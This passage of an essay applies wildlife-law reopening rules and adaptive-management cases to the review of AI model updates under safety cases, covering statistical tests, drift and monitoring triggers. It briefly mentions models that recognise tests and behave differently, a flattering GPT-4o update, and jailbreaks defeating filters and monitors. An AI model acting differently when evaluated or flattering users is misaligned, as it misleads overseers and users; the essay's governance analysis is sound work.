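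In a one-sided test at 95% confidence, the lab calculates an upper bound on the increase and checks that it is below the margin. If *p* is the baseline's observed failure rate, *q* is the update's, and each version runs through *n* independent trials, a standard approximation is:

upper bound = (*q* − *p*) + 1.645 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

The upper bound on an update's increase in failure rate is the observed increase plus an allowance for chance variation in the sample. The update passes if this bound is below the margin. In one example, the baseline fails 200 of 10,000 trials, or 2%, and the margin is 1 percentage point. An update that fails 225 of 10,000 is 0.25 points worse, and the allowance is 0.34 points, so the upper bound is 0.59 points and the update passes. With the same baseline, an update can fail at most 264 of 10,000 trials and still pass.

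An update can do as well as the baseline and still fail this check if the test is too small to rule out a one-point increase. For example, if the lab ran only 1,000 trials of each version and both failed 2% of them, the upper bound on the increase would be 1.03 points. The lab therefore has a good reason to run larger tests.

The lab must also set the number of attempts in advance. An update that is truly one point worse has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a lab tested 20 such updates, with fresh trials of both versions each time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The lab should choose its candidate before the final test and report every failed attempt to the reviewer.

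The choice of margin depends on how much harm the added failures could do, not on statistics. A margin of one percentage point would allow failures to rise by half, from 2% to 3%. That increase might be tolerable for rude replies but would be far too much for instructions on making a pathogen. Each important claim in the safety case needs its own test and margin, so that an improvement on one can't hide a decline on another.

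### Drift across a series of updates

Even a well-run test can fail to protect users if the lab compares each update with the one before. Suppose the lab ships ten updates in a row, each with an observed failure rate 0.25 points higher than the last. The table uses the same margin and 10,000 trials per version. An update passes if the upper bound is below 1.

| Update | Observed failure rate | Upper bound against predecessor | Upper bound against approved baseline |
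|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25% | 0.59 (pass) | 0.59 (pass) |
| 2 | 2.50% | 0.60 (pass) | 0.84 (pass) |
| 3 | 2.75% | 0.62 (pass) | 1.10 (fail) |
| 5 | 3.25% | 0.65 (pass) | 1.62 (fail) |
| 10 | 4.50% | 0.73 (pass) | 2.91 (fail) |

All ten updates pass when each is tested against its predecessor, yet the final model fails more than twice as often as the version the reviewer approved. Statisticians call this problem "biocreep" in drug trials, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last but close enough to pass. If the updates are tested against the approved baseline instead, the third one fails the test and the lab has to stop. Its observed increase in failure rate is only 0.75 points, but the test can't rule out a true increase of more than one point.

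The nuclear rule limits drift differently, by shrinking the allowance after each dose increase. The NRC judges each change against the plant as it now exists, not as first licensed. This resembles the mistake in the table, but each increase can be only 10% of the remaining margin. An operator that used the full allowance ten times would use up about 65% of its original margin and could never reach the limit. In the example, with a limit of 3%, this would allow an increase of 0.1 points, then 0.09, and so on, reaching about 2.65% after ten updates.

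This works for radiation doses because engineers calculate them, but a lab has to estimate failure rates from samples. It would need more than 100,000 trials of each version to rule out an increase of 0.1 points, even if it observed no difference. Comparing every update with the approved baseline takes far fewer trials. The lab can still compare each update with its predecessor to find out which one caused a decline, but passing that comparison shouldn't be enough to ship an update.

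If each update is checked against the approved baseline, one update could cut the failure rate to 1% and the next could raise it to 2.5% and still pass. In 1999, some nuclear companies raised the opposite problem with a rule that compares each change with the current plant. An operator that had made its plant safer could later need approval for an increase in risk that would not otherwise have required it. A lab under such a rule might hesitate to ship a temporary safety improvement. I would keep the original limit for the approval, but require the lab to explain any large decline in safety from the version in use.

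The lab also needs an accurate record of what it has changed. NRC regional staff found that San Onofre's safety report didn't reflect many of the changes made to its steam generators over 25 years. The Inspector General looked at the 21 most recent updates to such reports in two NRC branches and found that staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. A lab updates its models much more often than a power plant changes its equipment, so it would have to record each update automatically.

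### What a pass can miss

A non-inferiority test can miss a change in the kind of failure. If the baseline's 200 failures were all instructions for picking locks and the update's 200 were all instructions for growing a pathogen, the two versions would have the same failure rate. A reviewer should therefore read a sample of the update's failures and check whether the safety case covers each kind, as criteria 5 and 6 would require. Because the test counts only the kinds of failure it was built to find, the lab also needs some open-ended testing, in which people look for problems without a fixed list of questions. The testers who thought the April 2025 GPT-4o felt slightly off were doing this informally.

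Rare failures are hard to find even when the lab knows what to look for. If an update fails none of 10,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million similar requests a day, that would be about 300 failures a day. For the most severe harms, the safety case can use a comparison of failure rates as evidence, but it also needs other evidence.

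A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose the lab tests its safeguards with 500 old jailbreaks, and none of them works on the baseline. They probably won't work on the update either, since labs train their models against known attacks, but a new attack might work far more often on the update than on the baseline. Similarly, if the baseline already answers 99% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge correctly, no update can score more than one percentage point higher, however much more it has learned. The lab has to replace such tests with harder ones and run the baseline on them too, which counts as a change of method and should go to the reviewer.

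Newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently as a result, running more trials only makes the lab more confident in a wrong estimate. The lab can make its tests more realistic. It can also count incidents after release, but by then users have been exposed to the update.

### Linking evidence to claims

The lab has to work out which parts of the safety case an update affects before it can run the right tests. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, drawing on methods from self-driving cars. The lab writes the safety case as a set of connected claims that software can check, and links the claims to their evidence and to measurable indicators, each with a threshold. When the evidence changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, the software flags the affected claims, and people then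 decide whether to revise the argument, gather new evidence or restrict the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, and did not try to show that the original argument was correct.

For example, a safety case might claim that misuse is unlikely to go unnoticed because a monitor catches 95% of it. That figure comes from tests of a particular monitor, so if the lab swaps in a cheaper one, the software flags the claim and every broader claim that depends on it, even if the main model hasn't changed. At San Onofre, a system like this could have flagged the 14 methods that the screening left out, if someone had linked each of them to the steam generators. It would not have corrected Mitsubishi's model, because the links were not the problem there.

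Progress since 2024 has been clearer on templates than on automation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January 2026, offers reusable templates but describes assuring constantly changing systems throughout their life as a challenge. Live systems produce more evidence than people can easily handle, and automatically rewriting a safety argument when a model's behaviour changes is computationally difficult. Developers also lack common standards and good tools, and would have to agree on which sources of live data to trust. The pause in OpenAI's training guidelines still depends on staff noticing that a new problem affects a safety case.

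Even without full automation, a lab could keep a table with one row for each claim in the safety case, listing the evidence for it, the date of that evidence and the components it depends on, such as the weights, system prompt, tools and monitors. The release software could then block an update until someone had either renewed the evidence in every affected row or explained in writing why it still applied. The table would miss any dependency nobody thought to enter, so the reviewer should check a sample of the rows, including some the lab had marked as unaffected.

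## The four legal grounds for reopening and how courts apply them

Pre-release checks test an update for problems the lab already knows about. Reopening conditions cover what comes to light later, such as accumulating failures, a flaw in the evidence, or a safeguard the lab promised but never delivered. Wildlife officials have used a short list of such conditions for decades, and many disputes over its meaning have gone to court.

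The list is in section 402.16(a) of the eCFR text. A federal agency must request a new consultation if it still has discretionary involvement in the action or control over it, and one of four things happens:

1. The project takes more animals than the incidental take statement allows.
2. New information shows that the action may affect a listed species or its critical habitat in a way, or to a degree, that the earlier review did not consider.
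3. The agency modifies the action in a way that causes an effect the biological opinion did not consider.
4. The Service lists a new species, or designates new critical habitat, that the action may affect.

None of the four grounds requires proof that a species is in danger, because the new consultation is meant to determine that. The second and fourth require only a possible effect. Most of the leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, and its rulings do not bind courts elsewhere.

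### Limits that nobody could exceed

The first ground is easiest to apply when the limit is a number. The Ninth Circuit gave several examples in *Arizona Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife* (2001). A telescope construction project could take six red squirrels a year. A landfill could take 52 snakes during construction and two a year after that. If the telescope project took a seventh squirrel in one year, the agency would have to reopen the consultation, without any need to debate the overall condition of the squirrel population.

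The Arizona case concerned a limit without a number. Ranchers wanted to graze cattle on Cow Flat, about 22,600 acres of national forest along the Blue River. Cattle could trample the loach minnow, a small fish in the river, and sediment from grazing could fill the gaps between stones where it spawned. The Fish and Wildlife Service expected some take but thought it would be hard to detect. It therefore treated the limit as exceeded if, among other things, "ecological conditions do not improve". Improvement could involve soil, plants, riverbanks or water temperature.

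The court agreed that the Fish and Wildlife Service could use ecological conditions as a surrogate for counting fish, but it struck down this one because the Service had not explained how a lack of improvement was connected to minnow deaths. The ranchers and the Forest Service also had no way to judge their compliance, because the decision was entirely up to the Fish and Wildlife Service.

Six years later, the Ninth Circuit rejected a clearer limit in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen* (2007). Two federal agencies planned about 75 timber sales in Oregon, and the take statement allowed the take of "all spotted owls" associated with the loss or downgrading of 22,227 acres of habitat. The court held that this limit could never cause a reopening because it was as large as the project itself. Even if far more owls lived there than anyone expected, the loggers could have harmed all of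 them without exceeding it.

The Fish and Wildlife Service argued that a take statement only has to lift the legal ban on harming animals, and need not include a trigger for reopening. The court replied that this would make the rules on monitoring and reopening meaningless. It also objected that the statement gave no numerical limit, since the Service had written that its owl surveys were out of date but never claimed that updating them was impossible.

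*Allen* also mentions the opposite mistake, a limit of "any individual" marine animal, which a lower court had rejected partly because nobody was likely to detect a single death. A limit can therefore look extremely strict and still never cause a review. The Service has continued to have trouble with take statements. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Moore*, the District of Arizona found that the challenged statements in a 2021 opinion failed to meet Section 7's requirements.

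Limits for AI models can go wrong in the same ways:

| Limit in a wildlife case | Effect | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "Ecological conditions do not improve" | Nobody can check compliance | "The model's overall safety does not improve" |
| "All spotted owls" on the affected land | The limit grows with the harm | "Errors arising from normal use" |
| "Any individual" marine animal | Nobody is likely to notice a breach | "Any answer that helps an attacker", for a product that keeps no logs |
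| Six red squirrels a year | A count settles the matter | "Six confirmed failures of the misuse monitor a year" |

Most limits for a model family will have to use surrogates for harm, because a lab rarely learns what people did with a model's answers. These surrogates should meet the same tests as those in wildlife law: a causal link to the harm, a good reason for not counting the harm directly, and a clear standard for when the limit is breached.

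Suppose a lab tests a model on 2,000 hazardous requests and sets the limit at 40 useful answers. The limit is clear, and the lab can explain that it doesn't see what users do after a conversation. The causal link is harder to establish, because the lab needs evidence that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model responds to both in the same way. The latter is increasingly doubtful for models that recognise tests.

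A cap on training compute is clear and easy to check, but it would usually fail on the causal link too, because the cases described earlier suggest that the amount of training is a poor guide to changes in a model's dispositions. User complaints are a reasonable surrogate for sycophancy, because people notice it, but a bad one for help with pathogens, because a user who wanted that help would have no reason to complain.

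A limit on harm also depends on the opinion that supports it. In *Allen*, the Service had withdrawn its approval for logging at least 5,383 acres of critical habitat but left the full take statement in place. The court held that the permission could not remain in force once the reasoning for it was gone. If a lab withdraws the part of a safety case that covers web browsing, for example, it should also lose its allowance for failures while browsing.

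One part of the Arizona ruling would be a poor precedent for AI safety cases. The court held that the Service could not impose a take statement just because harm was possible. For one allotment, the theory of harm depended on two-inch fish crossing 1,000 feet of dry streambed and climbing waterfalls up to three feet high. A court can fairly expect officials to have better evidence before they restrict a rancher. But in a safety case, the developer has to show that its system is safe, so a reviewer should be able to set a limit on pathogen assistance before anyone has seen the model provide any.

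### How much new information is enough

The leading case on new information arose from a broken promise to protect marshland. The Army Corps of Engineers was sponsoring a flood-control channel in southern San Diego County as part of a combined project with a highway. The channel would destroy more than 40 acres of marsh used by two endangered birds, the California least tern and the light-footed clapper rail. The Fish and Wildlife Service accepted the project in 1981 on the understanding that a public agency would acquire and protect 188 acres of marsh nearby.

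In December 1984 the county promised to hand over that land within a year, but it didn't. By August 1986 it had signed an agreement that would leave other parties with seven easements, or rights to use parts of the marsh. The Corps and the Service thought these would reduce or eliminate the land's value to the birds. The Service asked to reopen the consultation. The Corps refused because it expected to obtain the land by suing the county and considered a new consultation premature.

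The Ninth Circuit ruled against the Corps in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1987). The Service had based its opinion on an assumption that no longer held, and it was unclear whether the lawsuit would fix the problem. The court held that the risk of the lawsuit failing "must be borne by the project, not by the endangered species". The Corps should not have waited until it was reasonably certain to lose the lawsuit before reopening consultation.

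An AI lab could easily get into the same position. Suppose a safety case allows a coding agent to use the internet because a new monitor will be running by March. In April the monitor is still unfinished, but the engineers are confident it will be ready soon. Under the reasoning in *Marsh*, the missed date is enough to reopen the case. The lab should not let the agent keep using the internet while it waits to see whether the engineers are right.

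The environmental groups in *Marsh* also pointed out that a state commission had approved a 440-room hotel and high-rise housing near the marsh, which the earlier opinions had not covered. The court held that this could not reopen the consultation, because the buildings were neither part of the federal project nor dependent on it, but that the Service would have to take them into account once the consultation had reopened for another reason. The court added that not every change or uncertainty in a long project requires a new consultation. The refuge, though, was the most important of the measures that the Service had considered necessary.

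New information can also concern a fact that was true all along. In 2016 a federal court in California considered a highway widening in Pacifica. The Service had counted the preservation of a 5.14-acre parcel as compensation for habitat damage, but it turned out that the city already had a legal duty to preserve that parcel. The project's net effect was therefore worse than the Service had believed, and the agencies had to reopen the consultation. Similarly, if a lab discovered that the questions from a safety test had been in the model's training data, the model's good score would be much weaker evidence, even though the model itself had not changed.

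*Memorandum Decision and Order* (2021), from a federal case in Idaho, contains a harder argument. The number of naturally produced steelhead passing Lower Granite Dam had fallen from an estimated 45,789 in the 2014–15 migration to 8,182 five years later. In April 2020, opponents of a Forest Service project told the agencies that this decline was new information about the project's effects. It is reasonable to count the decline as relevant to those effects, even though the project had not caused all of it, because a given loss of fish does more damage to a population that is 82% smaller.

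This argument matters for AI because the world can change around an unchanged model. A safety case might assume that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. If several large sellers stopped screening, the same answer from the model would become more dangerous. The hotel ruling in *Marsh* suggests that a rule copied directly from wildlife law might miss some such changes. A family approval should therefore list the outside conditions its argument relies on, and be reopened if there is good reason to think one of them has failed.

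Courts have also disagreed about how cautious officials should be when the evidence is uncertain. The court in *Marsh* relied on a congressional report that called for giving endangered species the benefit of the doubt. In a 2023 case about lobster fishing and the North Atlantic right whale, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of similar language. It held that officials may not simply adopt worst-case assumptions and must try to resolve or describe the uncertainty using accepted scientific methods. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service said in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Regulations for Interagency Cooperation* (2024) that they expected the ruling to have limited effects on their work.

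The two positions can be reconciled for AI. The lobster case concerned the conclusions of a biological opinion, while *Marsh* concerned whether to start a new consultation. A lab can likewise reopen a safety case because of a credible suspicion, then decide the outcome using its best estimate rather than the worst case. Reopening should require less evidence than the final decision, since the review is meant to find out whether the suspicion is correct.

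That threshold can't be so low that every jailbreak reopens the entire case, or the staff would never finish a review. A sensible condition would cover information that, if correct, would make an important claim in the safety case false or leave it without adequate evidence. A jailbreak that gets past one filter but not the misuse monitor might need only a patch and a note, while one that defeats both would reopen the case if the argument depends on at least one of them working.

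### Modified actions and neglected duties

Small changes to a project do not automatically require a new consultation. According to ELR's summary of *Pacific Legal Found. v. Watt* (1983), the Environmental Protection Agency had approved an insubstantial modification to sewage treatment projects it was funding for Los Angeles, and the Ninth Circuit held that the agency didn't need to consult again. The third ground leads to much the same result, because a modification matters only if it causes an effect that the earlier opinion did not consider.

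An agency can also modify an action by failing to do part of it. In 1997 environmental groups challenged more than 1,000 grazing permits in Arizona and New Mexico. The Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service could not easily review so many permits individually, so they agreed on general conditions called guidance criteria, an arrangement very close to a family approval. If an area met the criteria, the Forest Service could presume the Fish and Wildlife Service agreed that grazing there was unlikely to harm protected species. The Forest Service had to confirm every year that the area still qualified.

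One of the areas was Water Canyon, 52,000 acres in Arizona where the Mexican spotted owl lived. Cattle could eat no more than 25% of the forage in ten of its pastures and 35% in the other four, partly to leave enough cover for the rodents that owls eat. The Forest Service had to measure every grazed pasture halfway through the period of use, while there was still time to move the cattle.

From 1999 to 2002, the Forest Service took measurements in only five of the 12 cases where it should have monitored a pasture, and not always on time. Some readings were well over the limit. One in 2000 was 39.5% in a pasture with a 25% limit, and the Forest Service made no changes in response. In 2002, a reading reached 72%.

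The trial judge excused this for Water Canyon because ranchers were grazing only 74 pairs of cows and calves, instead of the 86 that the plan allowed. The judge inferred that fewer cattle would eat less grass and so keep grazing within the limits. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Forest Guardians v. Johanns* (2006). Nobody had shown that cattle numbers were reliable enough to replace the measurements, and the 72% reading came from a year with only 74 pairs. The court held that the inadequate monitoring, together with the excessive readings, amounted to a modification of the action.

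The Forest Service complained that its opponents were treating the monitoring conditions as rigid rules. The court replied that the agency had agreed to those conditions in return for a favourable finding. It also said that isolated lapses would not always require a new consultation. But the failures at Water Canyon were regular and concerned the measurements that were supposed to keep the finding valid.

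For a model family, the same principle would make skipped tests a ground for reopening. Suppose a lab promises to test monthly whether its model will help with cyberattacks, then skips four months because fewer people than expected are using the product. Low use might reduce the total harm, but the model could still have become more willing to help attackers. An approval could require the lab to correct one late test promptly, and require the case to be reopened after two missed tests in a row. For the most dangerous capabilities, a single missed test might be enough to reopen it.

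Two days before filing its brief in the appeal, the Forest Service reopened the consultation on Water Canyon, and the Fish and Wildlife Service again agreed that grazing was unlikely to harm protected species. The first finding had depended on annual checks that the Forest Service mostly had not done, so neither agency could have been confident of the answer beforehand. The unchanged finding is therefore weak evidence that reopening is a formality.

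### Promises outside the approved action

The third ground covers only changes to the action that the Service reviewed. This limit mattered in a dispute over the Ruby Pipeline, which carries natural gas from Wyoming to Oregon. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that the pipeline would not jeopardise protected fish, relying partly on conservation measures that it treated as separate from the project. The Ninth Circuit rejected that approach in *Center for Biological Diversity v. BLM* (2012).

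Dropping a measure that is part of the approved action modifies the action and may require a new consultation. If the measure is outside the action, a company could abandon it without changing the approved project on paper, and the project would keep a favourable opinion based partly on the abandoned measure. *Marsh* was different because the Service had made the refuge a necessary condition of its approval.

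The current regulations make it particularly important to include such measures. Once an agency puts a protective measure in its proposed action, the Service can rely on it without further proof of binding plans. The duty to reopen the consultation is then one of the main protections against the agency failing to carry out the measure.

An AI safety case might rely on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, but list only the model, filters and monitor in its scope. The lab could then end the bounty and truthfully report that it had not changed the approved system. The scope should therefore include every measure the argument relies on, with a named owner and a date by which it must be working. A lab can't promise that another company will keep screening DNA orders, so it should list safeguards like that among the outside conditions it watches for new information.

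### New species and old forest plans

The fourth ground has caused the most political conflict, because listing a species can affect plans that an agency finished years earlier. Federal officials listed the Snake River chinook salmon as threatened after the Forest Service had adopted plans for two national forests. In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had to consult on those plans. According to ELR's *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), the court upheld a ban on new timber sales, grazing permits and road projects in those forests until consultation began.

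The court treated forest plans as ongoing actions because they continue to govern what happens in a forest after they are adopted. The Forest Service later argued that a Supreme Court ruling under another environmental law had undermined this reasoning, and that argument was central to a case about the Canada lynx.

The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the lynx as threatened in 2000. In 2006 it designated 1,841 square miles of critical habitat, none of it in national forests. In March 2007, the Forest Service adopted protections for the lynx in its plans for 18 forests, and the Fish and Wildlife Service approved them in an opinion, noting that the forests contained no critical habitat. In July 2007, the Fish and Wildlife Service announced that a senior official had improperly influenced the 2006 designation. Its revised map, issued in 2009, covered 39,000 square miles and included land in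 11 national forests.

The Forest Service refused to consult again on the plans because it regarded them as complete. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. United States Forest Service* (2015). The court did not decide whether the holding in *Pacific Rivers* that such plans are ongoing was still correct, because the reopening rule depends on whether the agency retains control. The Forest Service controlled its own plans and had even reopened consultation voluntarily for some forests.

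The government thought this would create work with little practical benefit. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2016) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the law does not require new consultation on a completed action with "no on-the-ground effects". Timber and grazing groups, led by the American Forest Resource Council (2016), filed a brief supporting the petition.

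Their position has some merit. A forest plan doesn't by itself cause any trees to be cut, and each logging project that might affect the lynx needs its own consultation. The Fish and Wildlife Service had already examined two projects in Montana's Gallatin National Forest and found that neither was likely to damage the new critical habitat. If every project gets a proper review, repeating the work for the whole plan could take staff away from reviewing projects that might do real harm.

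In its reply to the petition, the Cottonwood Environmental Law Center (2016) emphasised that the new critical habitat covered 12 million acres of national forest. The Ninth Circuit had found that the project reviews relied heavily on the 2007 opinion, whose analysis predated the habitat designation, and that they didn't examine the combined effects across the region. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

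I find the court's answer persuasive as long as later reviews rely on the original one, as they do under a family approval. A lab that tests an update against the approved baseline assumes that the original safety case considered the right hazards. If that case missed a hazard, each later review can miss it too, however carefully the lab runs its tests.

In March 2018 Congress partly reversed the result of *Cottonwood*. Under section 402.16(b), the Forest Service does not have to reopen an existing forest plan just because the Fish and Wildlife Service or NMFS lists a new species or designates new habitat. Individual projects that may affect the species or habitat still need their own consultation. The exemption ends once the plan is at least 15 years old and at least five years have passed since the listing or designation, or since the 2018 law if that is later.

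For example, if the Forest Service adopted a plan in 2005 and the government listed an owl in 2024, the exemption for that owl would last until 2029. If the agency had adopted the plan in 2020, it would last until 2035. The exemption applies only to new listings and designations, so if researchers discovered that logging harmed an already listed owl in an unexpected way, the agency could still have to reopen the plan on the ground of new information.

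AI labs could use a much shorter version of this compromise. When a reviewer adds a hazard to the list that safety cases must cover, the lab could postpone rewriting the whole case until its next scheduled renewal, but would have to test every new update for that hazard in the meantime. This would avoid repeated rewrites if reviewers added several hazards within a few months.

The exemption should not cover a model that is already in use. Congress could reasonably postpone reviewing a forest plan because a plan has no effect until somebody approves a project. A deployed model answers questions every day, so it already affects people. If the new hazard is manipulation of lonely users, for instance, the lab should promptly test the current version for it, even if the rest of the safety case can wait.

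### Retained control and released weights

All four grounds apply only if the agency still has some power over the action. In 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service gave the Simpson Timber Company a 30-year permit to take a limited number of northern spotted owls while logging in northern California. The government then listed two more species found on the company's 380,000 acres, the marbled murrelet within months and the coho salmon nearly five years later. An environmental group sued to make the Service reconsider the permit.

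The Service would review the company's compliance after ten years and could suspend the permit for a significant violation. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Environmental Protection Information Center v. Simpson Timber Company* (2001) that this authority was not enough, because the Service needed the power to take steps for the benefit of the newly listed species, and the court found no such power in the permit. A general regulation allowed the Service to amend any permit for just cause, but the court didn't count it, because otherwise the Service would always have enough control and the condition would have no effect.

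Judge Nelson disagreed because the rule requires discretionary control but does not require the agency to have reserved it for a particular purpose. The company had also promised measures to help "other species of concern", and the Service could suspend the permit if the company broke that promise. Nelson's reading fits the words of the rule better, but the majority reasonably worried about holding a company to terms it had never accepted.

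*Simpson* and *Cottonwood* reached different results because the agencies had different amounts of control. In *Cottonwood*, the Forest Service wrote its own plans and could rewrite them. In *Simpson*, the government had authorised a private company's work and could change the terms only as far as the permit allowed.

A model that a lab runs on its own servers resembles the forest plan because the lab can still change the system prompt, add a filter, restrict access or return to an earlier version. Once the lab publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people have downloaded. A reopening rule based on *Simpson* might not apply to those copies, so the release that is hardest to reverse would get the least review afterwards.

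In *Simpson*, the company still had no permission to take murrelets or salmon, and the Service could revoke the owl permit if the logging took either. A lab has no comparable power over someone who has downloaded its weights, because the model would keep working even if the lab revoked the licence.

Reopening the safety case would still have some value. The lab could warn users, publish a safer version, ask hosting companies to remove the old one and delay the release of a related model. Information about a newly discovered capability could also help people defend against its misuse. The duty to reopen should therefore continue after the weights are public, even though the lab can no longer fix every copy.

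But the original approval should not depend on any of those steps working. A safety case for public weights has to hold even if some users remove the safeguards, ignore later warnings and fine-tune the model for dangerous purposes. An argument that depends on the lab patching new jailbreaks does not support the release.

Some arrangements fall between these two. A bank might pay for a fixed version of a model for two years, or a hospital might run one on its own computers. If the contract guarantees that the version won't change, the lab may have no right to act on a hazard it discovers later. *Simpson* suggests that a vague right to make changes for good cause could lead to a dispute. The contract should state that the lab may restrict or withdraw the model because of a hazard that the original safety case didn't mention, and the lab should test that it can do so before the customer depends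 on the model.

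## Monitoring thresholds and the record of adaptive management

A family approval depends on the lab's promise to watch what happens after release and change course if necessary. Conservation agencies have made similar promises for decades under the name of adaptive management, and their record is mostly disappointing. Many programmes never collected the data they needed, and others collected it without deciding beforehand how they would respond to a bad result.

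### Experiments and simple adjustments

The ecologists C.S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the mid-1970s. According to Rist's *Adaptive management*, they were responding to the uncertainty of management and to frustration with attempts to predict nature by modelling it. They wanted managers to treat policies as experiments. Suppose an agency doesn't know whether fishing or warm water is causing salmon to decline. It could write down what each explanation predicts, close half of its rivers to fishing for five years, count the salmon in all of them, and use the result to set later fishing rules.

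An agency that simply cut the catch whenever salmon numbers fell would also be monitoring and adjusting. But if the numbers recovered, it wouldn't know whether the cut or a run of cold years had helped. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, calls this approach trial and error, which can solve a particular problem without explaining it.

Ecologists also distinguish between active and passive adaptive management. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) favours a definition under which both kinds of manager try to improve the ecosystem, but active managers also choose some actions to learn from them. Passive management can be cheaper, and makes sense when more knowledge would hardly change the decision.

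AI labs are better placed to run experiments than most ecologists. A lab can give two versions of an update to randomly chosen users, compare the results within days and withdraw the worse one. For example, OpenAI could have tested the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o separately and together to find out which caused the flattery. Labs should run such experiments only when the possible harms are mild and reversible. They should not release a model to find out whether it helps people make pathogens.

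Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, list questions for deciding whether a problem suits adaptive management. Among other things, the decision must recur, the manager must have the authority to act, and it must be possible to change later decisions in light of the results. Routine updates to a model on the lab's own servers meet these conditions fairly well. Publishing a model's weights doesn't, because the lab can make that decision only once.

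### What the reviews found

Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, from restoring desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed, in that nobody carried out the planned experiment. The few experiments that did go ahead had serious monitoring problems. Walters attributed most of the failures to too little money and staff for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of running a complicated new programme.

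Westgate and colleagues searched a database of scientific articles in October 2011 and found 1,336 that discussed adaptive management, but only 61 that claimed to describe its use. Those 61 covered 54 separate projects. Half of the projects had quantitative results, and only 13 compared the results with a model of how the ecosystem worked. Four of the 13 lasted longer than ten years.

These numbers probably understate how much adaptive management was going on, because agencies don't publish everything they do. Another 58 articles, many of them recent, described projects that were just starting. Both reviews mainly assessed whether managers had learned anything in a structured way, and a programme could protect its fish even if its managers had not.

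The research most relevant to a family approval concerns triggers. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, define a trigger as a commitment, negotiated in advance, to take certain actions if monitoring shows a certain result. They compare triggers to traffic lights. At a yellow light, an agency might slow drilling or require more protection for wildlife, while a red light marks a legal standard the agency must not cross.

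Nie and Schultz examined eight cases and concluded that most were really contingency planning, because the agencies had decided how to respond to a problem but had no way of learning what caused it. The journal article that followed, *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), looked closely at three cases. None of the plans included controls or feedback loops identified in advance. The monitoring and the promised responses were often hard to enforce, and people argued over who should design, interpret and pay for the monitoring.

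The lack of experiments matters less for a reopening condition than for ecology. If serious incidents double, the lab should reopen the safety case whether or not it knows why. It will need to find the cause to fix the problem, but it can do that during the review. The weak enforcement is more worrying, because a reopening condition that nobody has to obey gives users no protection.

In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl (2016) found that U.S. law gives agencies wide discretion, but that American courts have still overturned some examples of what they call "AM-lite", a diluted version of adaptive management. In those cases, judges wanted a reasonable likelihood that the promised learning and adjustment would happen. Fischman and Ruhl also describe a conflict, which courts cannot remove, between the flexibility that adaptive management needs and administrative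 law's emphasis on transparency, public participation and final decisions.

Johnson and Pine offer a more recent explanation, based on their experience and earlier research rather than a new count of projects. They argue that the failures are predictable because officials who admit uncertainty or reverse a decision risk criticism. AI labs have the same problem, since an employee who reports that an update is failing may delay a product and embarrass whoever approved it. A threshold fixed in advance is useful partly because it doesn't depend on someone volunteering bad news.

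### The delta smelt and the duty to hold a meeting

The delta smelt is a small fish found only in the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California. A federal and a state water project pump water out of the delta, and fish caught at the pumps usually die. In February 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a long-term plan for the projects that included more pumping. The Service accepted that the plan would harm smelt, but expected protective measures, mainly a "risk assessment matrix", to avoid or minimise the harm.

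The matrix had six criteria, including the previous autumn's survey of smelt, the water temperature, the distance between the fish and the pumps, and the number of fish caught at the pumps. If conditions met any of the criteria, a working group of experts from several agencies would decide whether to meet. The group could recommend pumping less water or changing the flow of a river, and a management team would then decide whether to do so.

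Some of this was well designed. The criterion for adult smelt divided the number caught at the pumps by the survey index, a measure of how many smelt there were. The autumn index fell from 863 in 1999 to 74 in 2004, the lowest on record. If the pumps had caught the same share of the population in both years, the raw catch would have dropped by 91%, making the fish look much safer than before.

The Service had based earlier catch limits on past catches, which was a different flaw. A biologist at California's Department of Water Resources pointed out that the limits were higher in drier years merely because the projects had caught more fish in past dry years. But smelt crowd together in those conditions and may be more vulnerable to the pumps. An AI lab would repeat this mistake if it treated last year's number of incidents as acceptable for this year.

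The matrix's main weakness was that, after an alarm, the working group did not have to recommend anything and the management team did not have to act. The Department of Water Resources defended this flexibility on the grounds that scientists could not estimate the total population or fully explain why it varied so much. It also pointed to the criterion for young smelt in May and June, which the designers had set at zero fish so that a single death would make the experts more watchful without forcing a meeting every time.

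In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the plan left everything to scientists' judgement, although they did need some room for it. The court described the matrix as essentially "an organizational flow chart" for holding meetings. The agencies could follow every step without protecting any smelt. The court therefore held that the Service could not rely on the matrix to conclude that the species would be safe.

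The court did not require a fixed response to every reading. It pointed to a conservation plan near Sacramento under which developers knew they would have to pay a fee, though managers could change the amount as they learned more.

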